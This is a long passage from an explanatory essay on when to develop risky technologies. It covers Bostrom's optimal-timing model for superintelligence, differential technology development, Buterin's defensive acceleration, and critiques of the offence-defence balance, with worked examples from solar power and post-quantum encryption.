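This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

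These are the limits for a choice between now and never. When people can wait for safety research, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of extinction if people launch superintelligence today, and r is the rate at which research lowers that risk. A person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1 in 40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative delay, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 8 months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and a little over 9 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

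A short wait makes sense if safety research is very slow, because waiting then gains little, or very fast, because most of the gains come early. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers can test the system during the pause, people should leave the launch date open and wait longer whenever the tests go badly. This is another case of option value, which depends on people being willing to act on a bad result.

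Some people alive today have more to gain from speed than others. Those who are old or ill may die during even a short delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch.

By the arithmetic behind the 97 per cent figure, even a plan that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 56. Bostrom's later models value extra years less once a life is long, which supports somewhat more caution. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the paper more completely in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out important considerations. Many people alive today care about their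 grandchildren and about humanity's survival, so even a policy based only on what they want might be much more cautious than one based on how long they would live.

### Which assumptions make the difference?

The stopping rule and Bostrom's model have the same structure, except that his model replaces the state risk with each person's 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying. We can therefore compare their assumptions by applying both to the same step. Each case below starts with a 20 per cent chance that the step ends in extinction, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

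| What people count and expect | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Only extinction counts; state risk is 0.2% a year | 22 years |
| The same, but state risk is 1% a year | 8 years |
| The same, but the step would not reduce state risk | As long as the step risk keeps falling |
| Only existing people's life expectancy counts; success raises it to 1,400 years | 8 months |
| The same, but people discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
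| Only existing people's life expectancy counts; success raises it to 60 years | 11 years |

How long to wait depends heavily on whether future generations count and on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. Someone who accepts Bostrom's moral premise but expects only 20 added years should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Both figures rest on guesses about the initial risk and the rate of research progress, so they are not forecasts.

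Researchers also disagree about what makes a technology safer. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, so waiting helps even if nobody uses the technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the risk changes only when technology does, so pausing development only prolongs the danger. Bostrom takes a position in between, expecting researchers to learn something before an AI system exists and much more once it does. The evidence that would settle this differs by technology. Toxicologists can test a chemical on animals before anyone sells it, but researchers can't test a complete AI system until they have built it.

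All these calculations also assume that somebody can choose the delay and then end it. Bostrom warns that a pause could come too early, move the work to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He adds that computer hardware could keep improving during a pause in AI development, making progress dangerously abrupt when it resumed. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and only the record of real pauses can show how often they happen.

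Finally, these models mostly treat the pace of progress as a single choice, but people can often speed up one technology and slow down another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

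## Can protective technologies be made to arrive first?

During the Warring States period in China, more than two thousand years ago, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed methods for defending besieged cities and taught these to threatened states, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. Sandberg thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to reduce the harm from others.

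The modern form of this idea is differential technology development, which means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. A single inventor or funder can start work on a protective technology, whereas a general pause requires nearly everyone to take part.

### Bostrom's principle and a narrower version

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which Nielsen (2024) quotes and discusses in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom argued that someone would probably evade a ban on a commercially attractive technology, and that with something like a self-replicating machine, a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast various technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial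 ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, he favored promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In 2019 he restated the principle and extended it to technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it. He advised researchers to think twice before speeding up the development of tools such as DNA synthesis machines, which could make dangerous work easier, and to favour technologies that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes.

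To follow Bostrom's principle, people have to decide which technologies are harmful and which are beneficial overall. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) proposes a narrower approach that uses the interactions between technologies to reduce a specific risk. For example, someone worried about an accidental release of an altered flu virus would ask which technologies would make that accident less likely or less harmful if they came sooner. They would not have to decide whether biotechnology as a whole is good, although they could still be wrong about what reduces the risk.

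Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, and his colleagues called the approach "differential technology development" in earlier drafts and described it as a way to come up with options, which people should then judge more broadly. This broader judgment is needed because a technology that reduces one risk may increase another.

### Why order matters if everything is eventually built

Bostrom argues that even if the technology completion conjecture is true, and people will eventually obtain every important capability, the order still matters. A protective technology that arrives before the dangerous one can prevent the harm altogether. If it arrives second, a shorter gap reduces the time people must rely on luck and weaker countermeasures. He adds that if societies are becoming better at handling dangerous inventions, it is safer for those inventions to come later. By the same reasoning,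 delay would make things worse if societies were becoming less capable.

Sandberg points out that whichever technology comes first tends to attract investment, set technical standards and shape the law. A safer technology that arrives later then has to compete with an established industry.

People cannot develop technologies in any order they like, because some inventions depend on others. Nobody could build a telescope without clear glass, and in 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg already saw that a heavy flying machine would need an engine that was powerful for its weight. People have more choice about when to develop inventions that are possible long before anyone makes the effort, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances.

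Sandberg thinks that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they would have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas. But he notes that Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and that the practice may have begun several centuries earlier. If it did, a protective technology existed before Columbus sailed and still did not save people in the Americas. Vaccines would have helped them only if somebody had brought them across the ocean and been willing to share them with people Europeans were conquering.

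### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Protective technologies reduce risk in different ways:

- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without a code.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous technology as it is and protect people from it. A universal flu vaccine could protect people against an altered virus as well as natural ones.
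- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk. New refrigerants replaced CFCs and kept food just as cold while doing much less damage to the ozone layer.

Each kind of protective technology needs cooperation from different people. A safety technology usually needs it from whoever controls the hazard, while potential victims can often adopt a defence themselves. A substitute has to appeal to the people who use the original technology.

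The history of permissive action links shows how much this cooperation matters. The American government began to require the locks in the 1960s, but Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented them and took many years to adopt them fully. By one account, officers may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros. Sandberg concludes that a safety technology often does little good if people add it to a system and an organisation that already work without it.

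### Closing a five-year gap

Suppose a hazardous technology arrives in year 10 and a protective one in year 15. In each year that people have the first without the second, there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster during the gap is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If someone shortens the gap to two years, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0%

Delaying the hazard until year 13 has the same effect in this calculation as bringing the protection forward to year 12. The result changes if the same research speeds up both technologies, or if people need time to install the protection.

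| | Hazard arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
| Protection comes three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2.0% |
| Hazard comes three years later | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2.0% |
| Both come three years sooner | Year 7 | Year 12 | 4.9% |
| Nobody intervenes, and installing the protection takes ten years | Year 10 | Years 15 to 25 | 9.6% |

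The last row assumes that installation proceeds at a steady rate and that the risk falls in proportion. People are half protected on average during those ten years, which is as dangerous as five more years without protection. Cutting installation from ten years to four would reduce the risk by as much as inventing the protection three years sooner. A government that funds only laboratories may therefore miss an equally good opportunity to reduce the risk by building factories or training staff.

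The example also treats the dates as certain. Suppose instead that the hazard arrives in year 10 and the protection is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 15. Although the protection arrives in year 10 on average, half the time it arrives five years after the hazard, and the overall chance of disaster is about 2.5 per cent. It is therefore safer to aim for protection well before the hazard is due.

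The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay at 1 per cent. It may rise as more people obtain the hazardous technology, or fall as they learn to handle it. The protection may be incomplete, and attackers may find ways around it.

Delaying a hazardous technology usually means losing more benefits than hastening a protective one, but it gives researchers time to work on every possible defence, including defences against dangers they have not yet noticed. Hastening one protective technology helps only if it protects against the danger that arises.

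Delaying superintelligent AI may also leave people exposed to other dangerous technologies. McAleese thinks an extra year's delay could still be worthwhile even if nobody delayed those technologies. But he would not delay superintelligent AI for hundreds of years, because one of the others, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, might arrive in the meantime.

Governments can also let a technology arrive but limit how widely people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a harmful technology that can become safe once people develop remedies, such as vaccines, safety research or new laws. It allows for remedies taking longer to develop when the technology is already in wide use. In that case, limiting its spread reduces the immediate harm and makes a remedy easier to find. Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, are a possible example, since fitting them to a few new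 weapons is easier than changing a large arsenal and the habits of the people who run it.

### What can change the order?

Governments, charities and companies can affect the timing of technologies through funding, regulation, purchasing and publication.

Funding is the easiest of these to use for protection. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse for a beneficial project, because it can go ahead if even one funder sees its value. If ten funders each have a 30 per cent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. But to stop a dangerous project, all ten have to refuse. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private donors and several states still paid for embryonic stem cell research.

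Money usually achieves most in neglected fields, where the first few studies can teach researchers a lot. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by at least a decade, but Sandberg considers them poor models. Each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was part of a contest with a rival. Efforts to develop protective technologies such as better air filters can rarely count on that much support.

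Regulators can require a safety technology or restrict a hazardous one. For example, they could require companies that sell custom DNA to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus. Sandberg thinks this screening also needs research, because checking orders against a list of known viruses will not catch a new design, and laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines.

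Restrictions work best when there are few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Nielsen reports that the United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and that rivals might need more than a decade to catch up. Delay is much harder when many groups are developing a technology. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about safety technologies, quotes Sandbrink and his colleagues as saying that in such cases coordination through international organisations may have the most influence.

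Nielsen also thinks that in 2002 Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. A lock won't stop a determined burglar, but most people still find it worth having. This is a good reply when the harm grows with the number of people who break the rules, as it did with CFCs, but it is much weaker when one breach could be fatal, the case that worried Bostrom.

Buyers can speed up a technology that already works but costs too much. If a government promises to buy a million doses of a new vaccine, companies have a reason to build a factory before an epidemic begins. Buyers can also insist on safety features, which may be quicker than passing a law.

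Scientists and journals can influence when technologies arrive by sharing protective methods freely and withholding the details of dangerous ones. The American government has similarly used secrecy orders on patents under a 1952 law. According to Sandberg, these orders seem to have kept inventions from the public and reduced later work based on them, even after officials lifted the orders. But secrecy can also keep information from people trying to build a defence.

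Sandberg also suggests that protective technologies are most likely to succeed if they act directly on the danger and people can measure their effect without first settling an argument about values. It helps if engineers can improve something that already exists, since entirely new tools may take too long or never work. The technology should also be cheap, easy to spread, and safe in its own right. For example, biologists could give modified organisms a different genetic code so that they cannot exchange genes with wild ones, but this would create a new danger if the altered organisms survived better than natural ones.

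He expects this approach to be more popular than bans, because scientists resist losing funding but welcome new funding. It loses that advantage when the new funding comes out of someone else's budget.

### Solar power

Solar power is a substitute technology that people have managed to speed up. Its early supporters worried mainly that fossil fuels would run out, and pollution and climate change later gave governments stronger reasons to support it.

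Solar modules cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and well under $1 by 2020. Sandberg gives the usual rule for this decline, which is that the price of a module falls by 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped doubles. After n doublings, the price is therefore 0.8ⁿ times what it was. Ten doublings reduce it by 89 per cent:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The rule gives a rough idea of how much purchasing can affect timing. If total shipments double every three years, this 89 per cent fall takes 30 years. If subsidies and government orders shorten the doubling time to two years, it takes 20. The lower price then attracts more customers, whose purchases make the next doubling happen sooner.

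This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of purchasing. Prices fall partly because manufacturers gain experience, but also because researchers make discoveries they might have made anyway. Lower prices also increase sales, so the correlation between sales and price cannot by itself show how much of the fall the sales caused. Sandberg adds that such curves can look smoother than they should because people study the technologies that survived. Even so, manufacturers would have had much less opportunity to learn if nobody had bought solar modules while they were expensive.

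Solar power also arrived very late, becoming competitive only after people had burned coal on an industrial scale for well over a century. But a late substitute can still do a lot of good when harm builds up gradually, because replacing each power station prevents further emissions. Sandberg and his colleagues argue in the abstract of a 2022 paper that the approach can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely. But the same delay in developing protection against an engineered virus might be disastrous.

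Finally, a substitute reduces risk only to the extent that it replaces the original. If people add solar power but burn as much coal as before, emissions don't fall.

### Encryption before quantum computers

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly. Sandberg calls the effort to replace this encryption a clear example of differential technology development. He overstates the threat when he says such computers could crack nearly all current systems, because encryption that uses one long secret key to both lock and unlock data would probably survive. But internet users rely on the vulnerable methods to exchange those keys and prove who they are.

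Mathematicians have devised replacements for the encryption in common use, based on problems that they think would be hard even for quantum computers. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began a public competition to choose among them, and it published its first three standards in August 2024. This protective technology was therefore invented and standardised before anyone had publicly demonstrated a quantum computer that could break the existing encryption.

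Installing it takes much longer, because programmers have to find every place where a system uses the old methods, including in equipment that was never meant to be updated. In 2022 the American government set 2035 as its target for removing as much of the danger from its own systems as it could. As of 2026 the standards are ready, but on that timetable the changeover will continue for years.

Quantum-resistant encryption may already be too late for some information. A spy can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. If such a computer arrives in 2040 and medical records have to stay private for 30 years, a spy who copied a record sent with the old encryption after 2010 could read it while it was still supposed to be private. To protect all such records, hospitals would have had to adopt the new encryption by 2010, 14 years before the standards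 for it existed.

This case nevertheless meets most of Sandberg's conditions. The danger follows from what a quantum computer can do, so mathematicians could foresee it decades ahead. The remedy acts directly on the problem, and people can often install it as a software update. Defenders also don't need the cooperation of whoever builds the quantum computer. An engineered virus would be harder to prepare for, because defenders may not know its design in advance and cannot immunize billions of people overnight.

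### Defensive acceleration

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that called for faster technological progress and dismissed its critics as believers in stagnation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded a month later with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted to accelerate some technologies more than others, especially those that help people defend themselves. He calls this defensive acceleration, or "d/acc".

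Buterin (2025) explains in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* that the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Bostrom's principle is to slow some technologies and speed up others, and Buterin mostly emphasises speeding up. This is practical because an engineer can start building an air filter or a disease sensor without waiting for a treaty. It also suits people who like technology and distrust regulators.

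Buterin's emphasis on decentralisation is a larger departure from Bostrom. Bostrom had suggested that some dangers might require a government to watch everyone, whereas Buterin prefers protection that does not depend on a powerful central authority. For example, a school that cleans its air protects its pupils from many airborne diseases without needing to know who might be trying to make one. But *Thinking Out Loud* observes that the tension between safety and decentralisation becomes more obvious as risks grow, and that efforts to slow AI have relied on large, powerful institutions.

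Buterin is also open to restraint. His 2025 essay proposed legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and a "soft pause" built into computer hardware. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), the pause could reduce the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. That would be far more drastic than anything most regulators have considered.

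By 2025 the idea had led to events and a source of funding for new companies. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) is a talk given at a one-day meeting during an Ethereum conference in November 2024. The meeting covered topics including computer security, defence against disease, ways to help the public judge information, and physical resilience. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, promoted a start-up programme when it released an interview with Buterin. The programme paid people's living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then spent another 12 weeks helping them prepare to raise money from other investors.

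In 2026 Buterin committed 16,384 units of Ethereum's currency, worth about $45 million, to projects of this kind. TodayOnChain reported that the money would support open and verifiable software, secure hardware, biotechnology, and tools for finance, communication and governance. Two other funds linked to him, Balvi and Kanro, have reportedly given more than $400 million to projects such as pandemic prevention and cleaner indoor air. But not all of this funding resulted from defensive acceleration, since Balvi was already active when he wrote the 2023 essay, in which he thanked its volunteers.

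These figures are mostly for what people have spent or planned. They do not measure how much safer anyone has become, and some of the projects might have gone ahead under another name. Owocki (2026) supports the movement but says in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that it has a funding problem. He wants somebody to map the field and check which projects reduce harm before directing money to them.

Buterin is optimistic partly because of history. He argues that when one generation of technology causes a problem, the next often solves it, as happened with smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. But in all these cases people had years to notice the damage and respond, which they might not have in a sudden global disaster.

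Nielsen's more general criticism is that people who favour differential development assume the cure for technology is more technology. They share this belief with people who want almost no limits on progress, and acting on it moves power towards those who understand and control technology. This criticism is a reason to ask who will own and operate the more powerful defences, though it does not show that an air filter is a bad idea.

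### Does defence have to succeed everywhere?

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a future in which almost anyone, including terrorists, can use powerful AI. If governments did not restrict it, defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction that AI helped people build. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences could keep up in every field, and they think biological weapons will be much easier to make than to stop.

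Some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose there are ten dangerous technologies, and for each of them there is a 95 per cent chance that an adequate defence arrives in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten do is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A defender who almost always succeeds would still have a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once.

But by the same arithmetic, partial success is valuable. If the chance for each technology had been 90 per cent, the chance of success in all ten would have been only 35 per cent. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration might avert some risks. They object to relying on it as a complete plan, and most of its supporters could agree.

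The ten chances may also not be independent, because some defences work against many threats at once. Clean indoor air would help against a natural flu, a laboratory accident and a deliberate attack. Faster vaccine production would too, even against a virus nobody had predicted. This improves the odds of complete success, although clean air would not stop a virus that spread in some other way.

In some fields, defence may improve relative to attack as both sides spend more. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers end up with about nine flaws that the defenders have missed. If each finds half, the number rises to 25, but if each finds 95 per cent, it falls to about five. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. This pattern depends on the program having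 a limited number of flaws and on defenders being able to repair them quickly, so the model applies poorly to the human body.

Faster science in general might also favour defenders. In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a version of Clancy's work on the costs and benefits of science, large organisations develop defences using the latest technology. Small groups, which include potential attackers, get the same capabilities T years later. If technology improves at a rate g each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to:

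(1 + g)ᵀ

If attackers are ten years behind defenders, the defenders' technology is 34 per cent better when progress is 3 per cent a year, and 79 per cent better when it is 6 per cent. This holds even if science produces far more ways to attack than to defend, because faster growth raises the ratio of the defenders' technology to the attackers', whatever its starting level.

The model also allows for AI that gives small groups early access to new capabilities. If AI gives them half of what they would otherwise lack, the defenders' lead shrinks to 15 per cent at the slower rate of growth and 28 per cent at the faster one. If it gives them all of it, faster science no longer helps. The model assumes that large organisations are the defenders, although governments have built most of the world's weapons of mass destruction. And a better ratio may not be enough, since a single weapon could still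 destroy a civilisation if none of its defences can stop it.

For such weapons, supporters of differential development have to rely on slowing the dangerous technology, the half of Bostrom's principle that Buterin emphasises less. Bostrom says that changing the order is not a solution by itself if a danger is long-lasting and protection against it is much harder to develop than the weapon. Slowing the weapon could still gain some time. Barnett and Scher suggest combining defensive technology with strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment, and they mention monitoring DNA synthesis as a low-cost way to reduce some biological risks. They expect effective supply controls to need much more government involvement, which many supporters of defensive acceleration had hoped to avoid.

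Barnett and Scher also think that defences against human attackers will not be enough if people cannot control the AI systems themselves. Sandberg would treat a reliable method of control as another safety technology, and argues that it should come before powerful AI. The two views are compatible, but Barnett and Scher think the research needed to control AI could take decades, so they want governments to build the ability to halt AI development before it is clear whether a halt will be needed.

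## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies reduce risk?

To develop protective technologies first, people have to recognise them before anyone has used them. Critics of differential technology development doubt that this is possible and say that "build the safe things first" is too vague to act on. Defenders of the precautionary principle could partly answer a similar complaint by specifying the harm, the evidence and the remedy. The complaint about differential technology development combines four problems: people may not know what a technology will do, the same tool may help both attackers and defenders, its effects may depend on who has it, and people may disagree about what counts as harm.

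### What the Soviet censors missed

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book about how radio waves scatter from the edges of objects. Sandberg cites the book as an example of failed anticipation. Ufimtsev had heard that his work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to block its publication.

The US Air Force's translation of the book came out in 1971, according to the electronics magazine Silicon Chip (2020). Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, came across it a few years later. According to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser*, he realised that engineers could use the theory to predict how an aircraft would reflect radar before they built it. This led to a computer program, ECHO 1, which shaped the design of the F-117, an attack aircraft that radar could barely detect.

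The Americans had the idea of stealth before they read Ufimtsev. Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth* points out that Convair had begun preliminary work on a stealthy aircraft in 1957. The censors would have had to know what American engineers were trying to do, and what they still lacked, to see the danger in Ufimtsev's theory. Overholser saw its use because he had an aircraft to design. A reviewer who knows only the discovery may therefore misjudge it, and should ask people who might use it.

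Inventors are not always better judges. Sandberg recalls that when the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible.

### When more knowledge does not settle the question

The censors did not know what Ufimtsev's theory would make possible. Better research or wider consultation can reduce that kind of ignorance but helps much less with the other three problems.

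A program that finds flaws in software helps the software's maintainers repair them and helps criminals break in. Someone could understand the program perfectly and still not know whether it is protective or dangerous, because that depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on what it finds.

In other cases the effect depends on who owns the technology and what else they have. Nielsen gives the example of vaccines, which protect people but could also let an army release a disease to which its own side was immune. Similarly, when Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in the 1980s, many analysts argued that it could make nuclear war more likely. The United States would have had less to fear from retaliation, so it might have been more willing to strike first, and the Soviet Union might have acted rashly because it expected this.

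People can also agree about what a technology does but disagree about whether that is good. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it could help governments enforce necessary rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Experiments with surveillance technology would not settle this disagreement.

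Bostrom's 2002 list also included superintelligence, partly because it could shorten the period between the invention of destructive nanotechnology and the arrival of defences against it. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether opinions changed because public worry has shifted from nanotechnology towards AI. If so, which technologies people consider protective depends partly on which danger is in the news.

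Despite these problems, a funder can do some good without being right every time. Suppose she backs 100 projects, each of which lowers some risk by 1 unit if she judged it correctly and raises it by 1 unit if she didn't. If she is right about 60 of them, she lowers the risk by 60 − 40 = 20 units. But if each mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good, she raises the risk by (40 × 3) − 60 = 60 units.

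In general, if a correct choice lowers the risk by G and a mistake raises it by L, the share of her choices that are correct has to be greater than:

L ÷ (G + L)

The chance of success at which a technology is just worth backing is 50 per cent when the possible gain and loss are equal, and 75 per cent when the loss is three times the gain. An air filter that doesn't work mostly wastes money, so a funder can back it on a rough guess. Sandberg mentions proposals for vaccines that would spread by themselves among wild animals. A mistake with those could be far more harmful, so a funder would need much better evidence.

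### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. If people could measure it, they could identify protective technologies as those that move the balance towards defence, and favour them. The usual measure is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker has to spend three dollars for every dollar the defender needs to stop him, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence.

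Scholars of international relations developed the concept of the offense-defense balance to explain war. When attack is easy, states can gain more by attacking and have more reason to fear that others will. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy made what became the classic criticism, that scholars had used the term for several different things, including how easily an army can take territory, how much each side has to spend, and how much a state gains by striking first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use in theory.

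Whether nuclear missiles favour attack or peace depends on the definition used. They favour attack if the definition compares costs, because a country can hardly protect its cities from them at any price. But if both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking first, so the missiles favour peace under a definition based on incentives.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds the same variety of meanings in discussions of computer security, where the balance may refer to spending, damage, vulnerability or difficulty. It suggests that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim is to shift it further towards defence either way. This is a sensible reply to Levy, but people still need to know which way a new tool will shift the balance.

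People have often been wrong about which technologies reduce risk. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note that before the First World War most analysts did not see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. They think that new kinds of weapon are especially hard to judge, because armies work out how to use them partly by trial and error. It should be easier to judge what happens when both sides get more of something they already have.

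Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example is a ground invasion in which both armies double in size. Which side benefits depends on how large the armies already are. When they are small, extra soldiers mostly help the attacker, who can send them through poorly guarded parts of the border. Once the defender has enough soldiers to guard the whole border, further growth helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and expect it wherever a defender has many points to protect.

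The earlier example of a program with 100 security flaws follows the same pattern. If there are N flaws, and attackers find a share a of them while defenders independently find and repair a share d, attackers can use:

N × a × (1 − d)

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in computer security, provides a way to say which side gains more from a little extra effort. It defines a ratio, R, of the attacker's marginal effectiveness to the defender's. When R is above 1, extra effort by the attacker does more harm than the same extra effort by the defender prevents. Applied to the formula for software flaws, the definition gives:

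R = (1 − d) ÷ a

R is 9 if both sides find 10 per cent of the flaws, 1 if they find 50 per cent, and about 0.05 if they find 95 per cent. The same tool can therefore strongly favour attackers at one level of investment and defenders at another. *The Adversarial Discount* calls R only "a local diagnostic", since the outcome also depends on costs and on how each side responds to the other. In the paper's more complicated model, attackers also use AI to weaken existing defences, which raises R once defenders have invested in them.

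A technology can also reduce risk for some defenders while increasing it for others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that large technology companies can afford the best defences, and that their customers get some of the benefit. But many of those customers also run their own software, which they have to protect themselves. A hospital with an old records system might become more vulnerable to attack even as the company that makes its phones becomes less so.

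Garfinkel and Dafoe rely on models of combat and on the logic of finite gaps, so their pattern is more a reasonable expectation than an established law, and it has exceptions. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that their review of military cases found wide variation, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It adds that even a very capable AI model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model.

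### Does the balance ever change much?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, has argued that new technologies rarely change the balance between attack and defense. The price of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won a decisive advantage. The price of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013, but showed almost no long-run trend. He suggests that a new tool seldom helps only one side because attackers also have to defend themselves. Hackers need secure computers, and invaders have to hold the land they take.

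However, war deaths are a poor measure of the balance, because they also depend on politics and on how long wars last. Cannons, for example, made many castles useless whether or not they changed the death rate. Tabarrok could also be right about states and wrong about individuals, since one person with explosives can kill far more than one person with a sword. The explanation about attackers does not apply to a terrorist who expects to die, because he has little to defend. Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the next invention will overturn relations between great powers, but it is weaker evidence about an engineered virus, because a rare disaster could still happen even if none appears in the record.

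The most thorough recent criticism of the concept comes from an essay that the Effective Altruism Forum republished in 2026 from The Course Correct. Its author thinks that people who want to accelerate defensive technologies make a mistake as soon as they talk about "the" balance, because every pair of opponents has at least two. Suppose a country called Countryland would have to spend three times as much to invade its rival, Nationplace, as Nationplace would need to spend to stop it. Nationplace, which has put nearly all its effort into attack, could invade Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need for its defence. Multiplying the two ratios gives a compound balance:

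3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

Because the result is below 1, both countries have a comparative advantage in attack, even though Countryland would find it expensive to invade.

Countryland could respond by building walls strong enough to change the second ratio to 1/1, which would raise the compound balance to 3 and give both countries a reason to stay on the defensive. But suppose a third country, Stateground, has contagious biological weapons and has held back from using them only because an epidemic might spread back to its own people. If the walls also keep travellers in, that is less likely to happen, so Stateground has less reason not to start an epidemic that could destroy Countryland, even though the walls protect it from Nationplace.

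The example is contrived, and the author accepts that an alliance with Stateground, or walls that people could still cross, might avoid the problem. But the dispute over Reagan's missile shield was a real case of the same kind. The criticism applies best to governments, which can attack as well as defend, and less to a lone terrorist, against whom everyone else is clearly the defender. Cleaning the air in schools is unlikely to provoke a war, although a government that could protect its whole population from a disease might be less afraid to release it.

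The author criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that innovation alone will make defenders safe, but does not oppose defensive technology itself. To correct this belief, the author proposes more work on alliances and on institutions that investigate threats. Supporters of defensive acceleration could accept most of this, but they would then have to say which attacker a technology protects against and how other possible attackers might respond.

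### Who decides, and what markets leave out

Funders already spend money on differential development, so they are judging which technologies reduce risk whether or not the concept is clear. Nielsen worries that poor definitions could lead them to create more problems than they solve. He has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. They might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to influence what people think.

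He therefore wants several independent groups to evaluate each line of work regularly. He also suggests historical surveys of which technologies turned out surprisingly well or badly, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. Independence matters because the people who understand a technology best have often built their careers on it. But outsiders may lack the knowledge to see a danger, as the Soviet censors did, so a review needs both outsiders and people who know the technology well.

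Ordinary markets already do some of this sorting. People notice a danger and producers respond, a process Nielsen calls the "safety loop". It works well in aviation, where people follow faults closely even when nobody dies. Car manufacturers face much weaker pressure, and cars are much more dangerous than planes.

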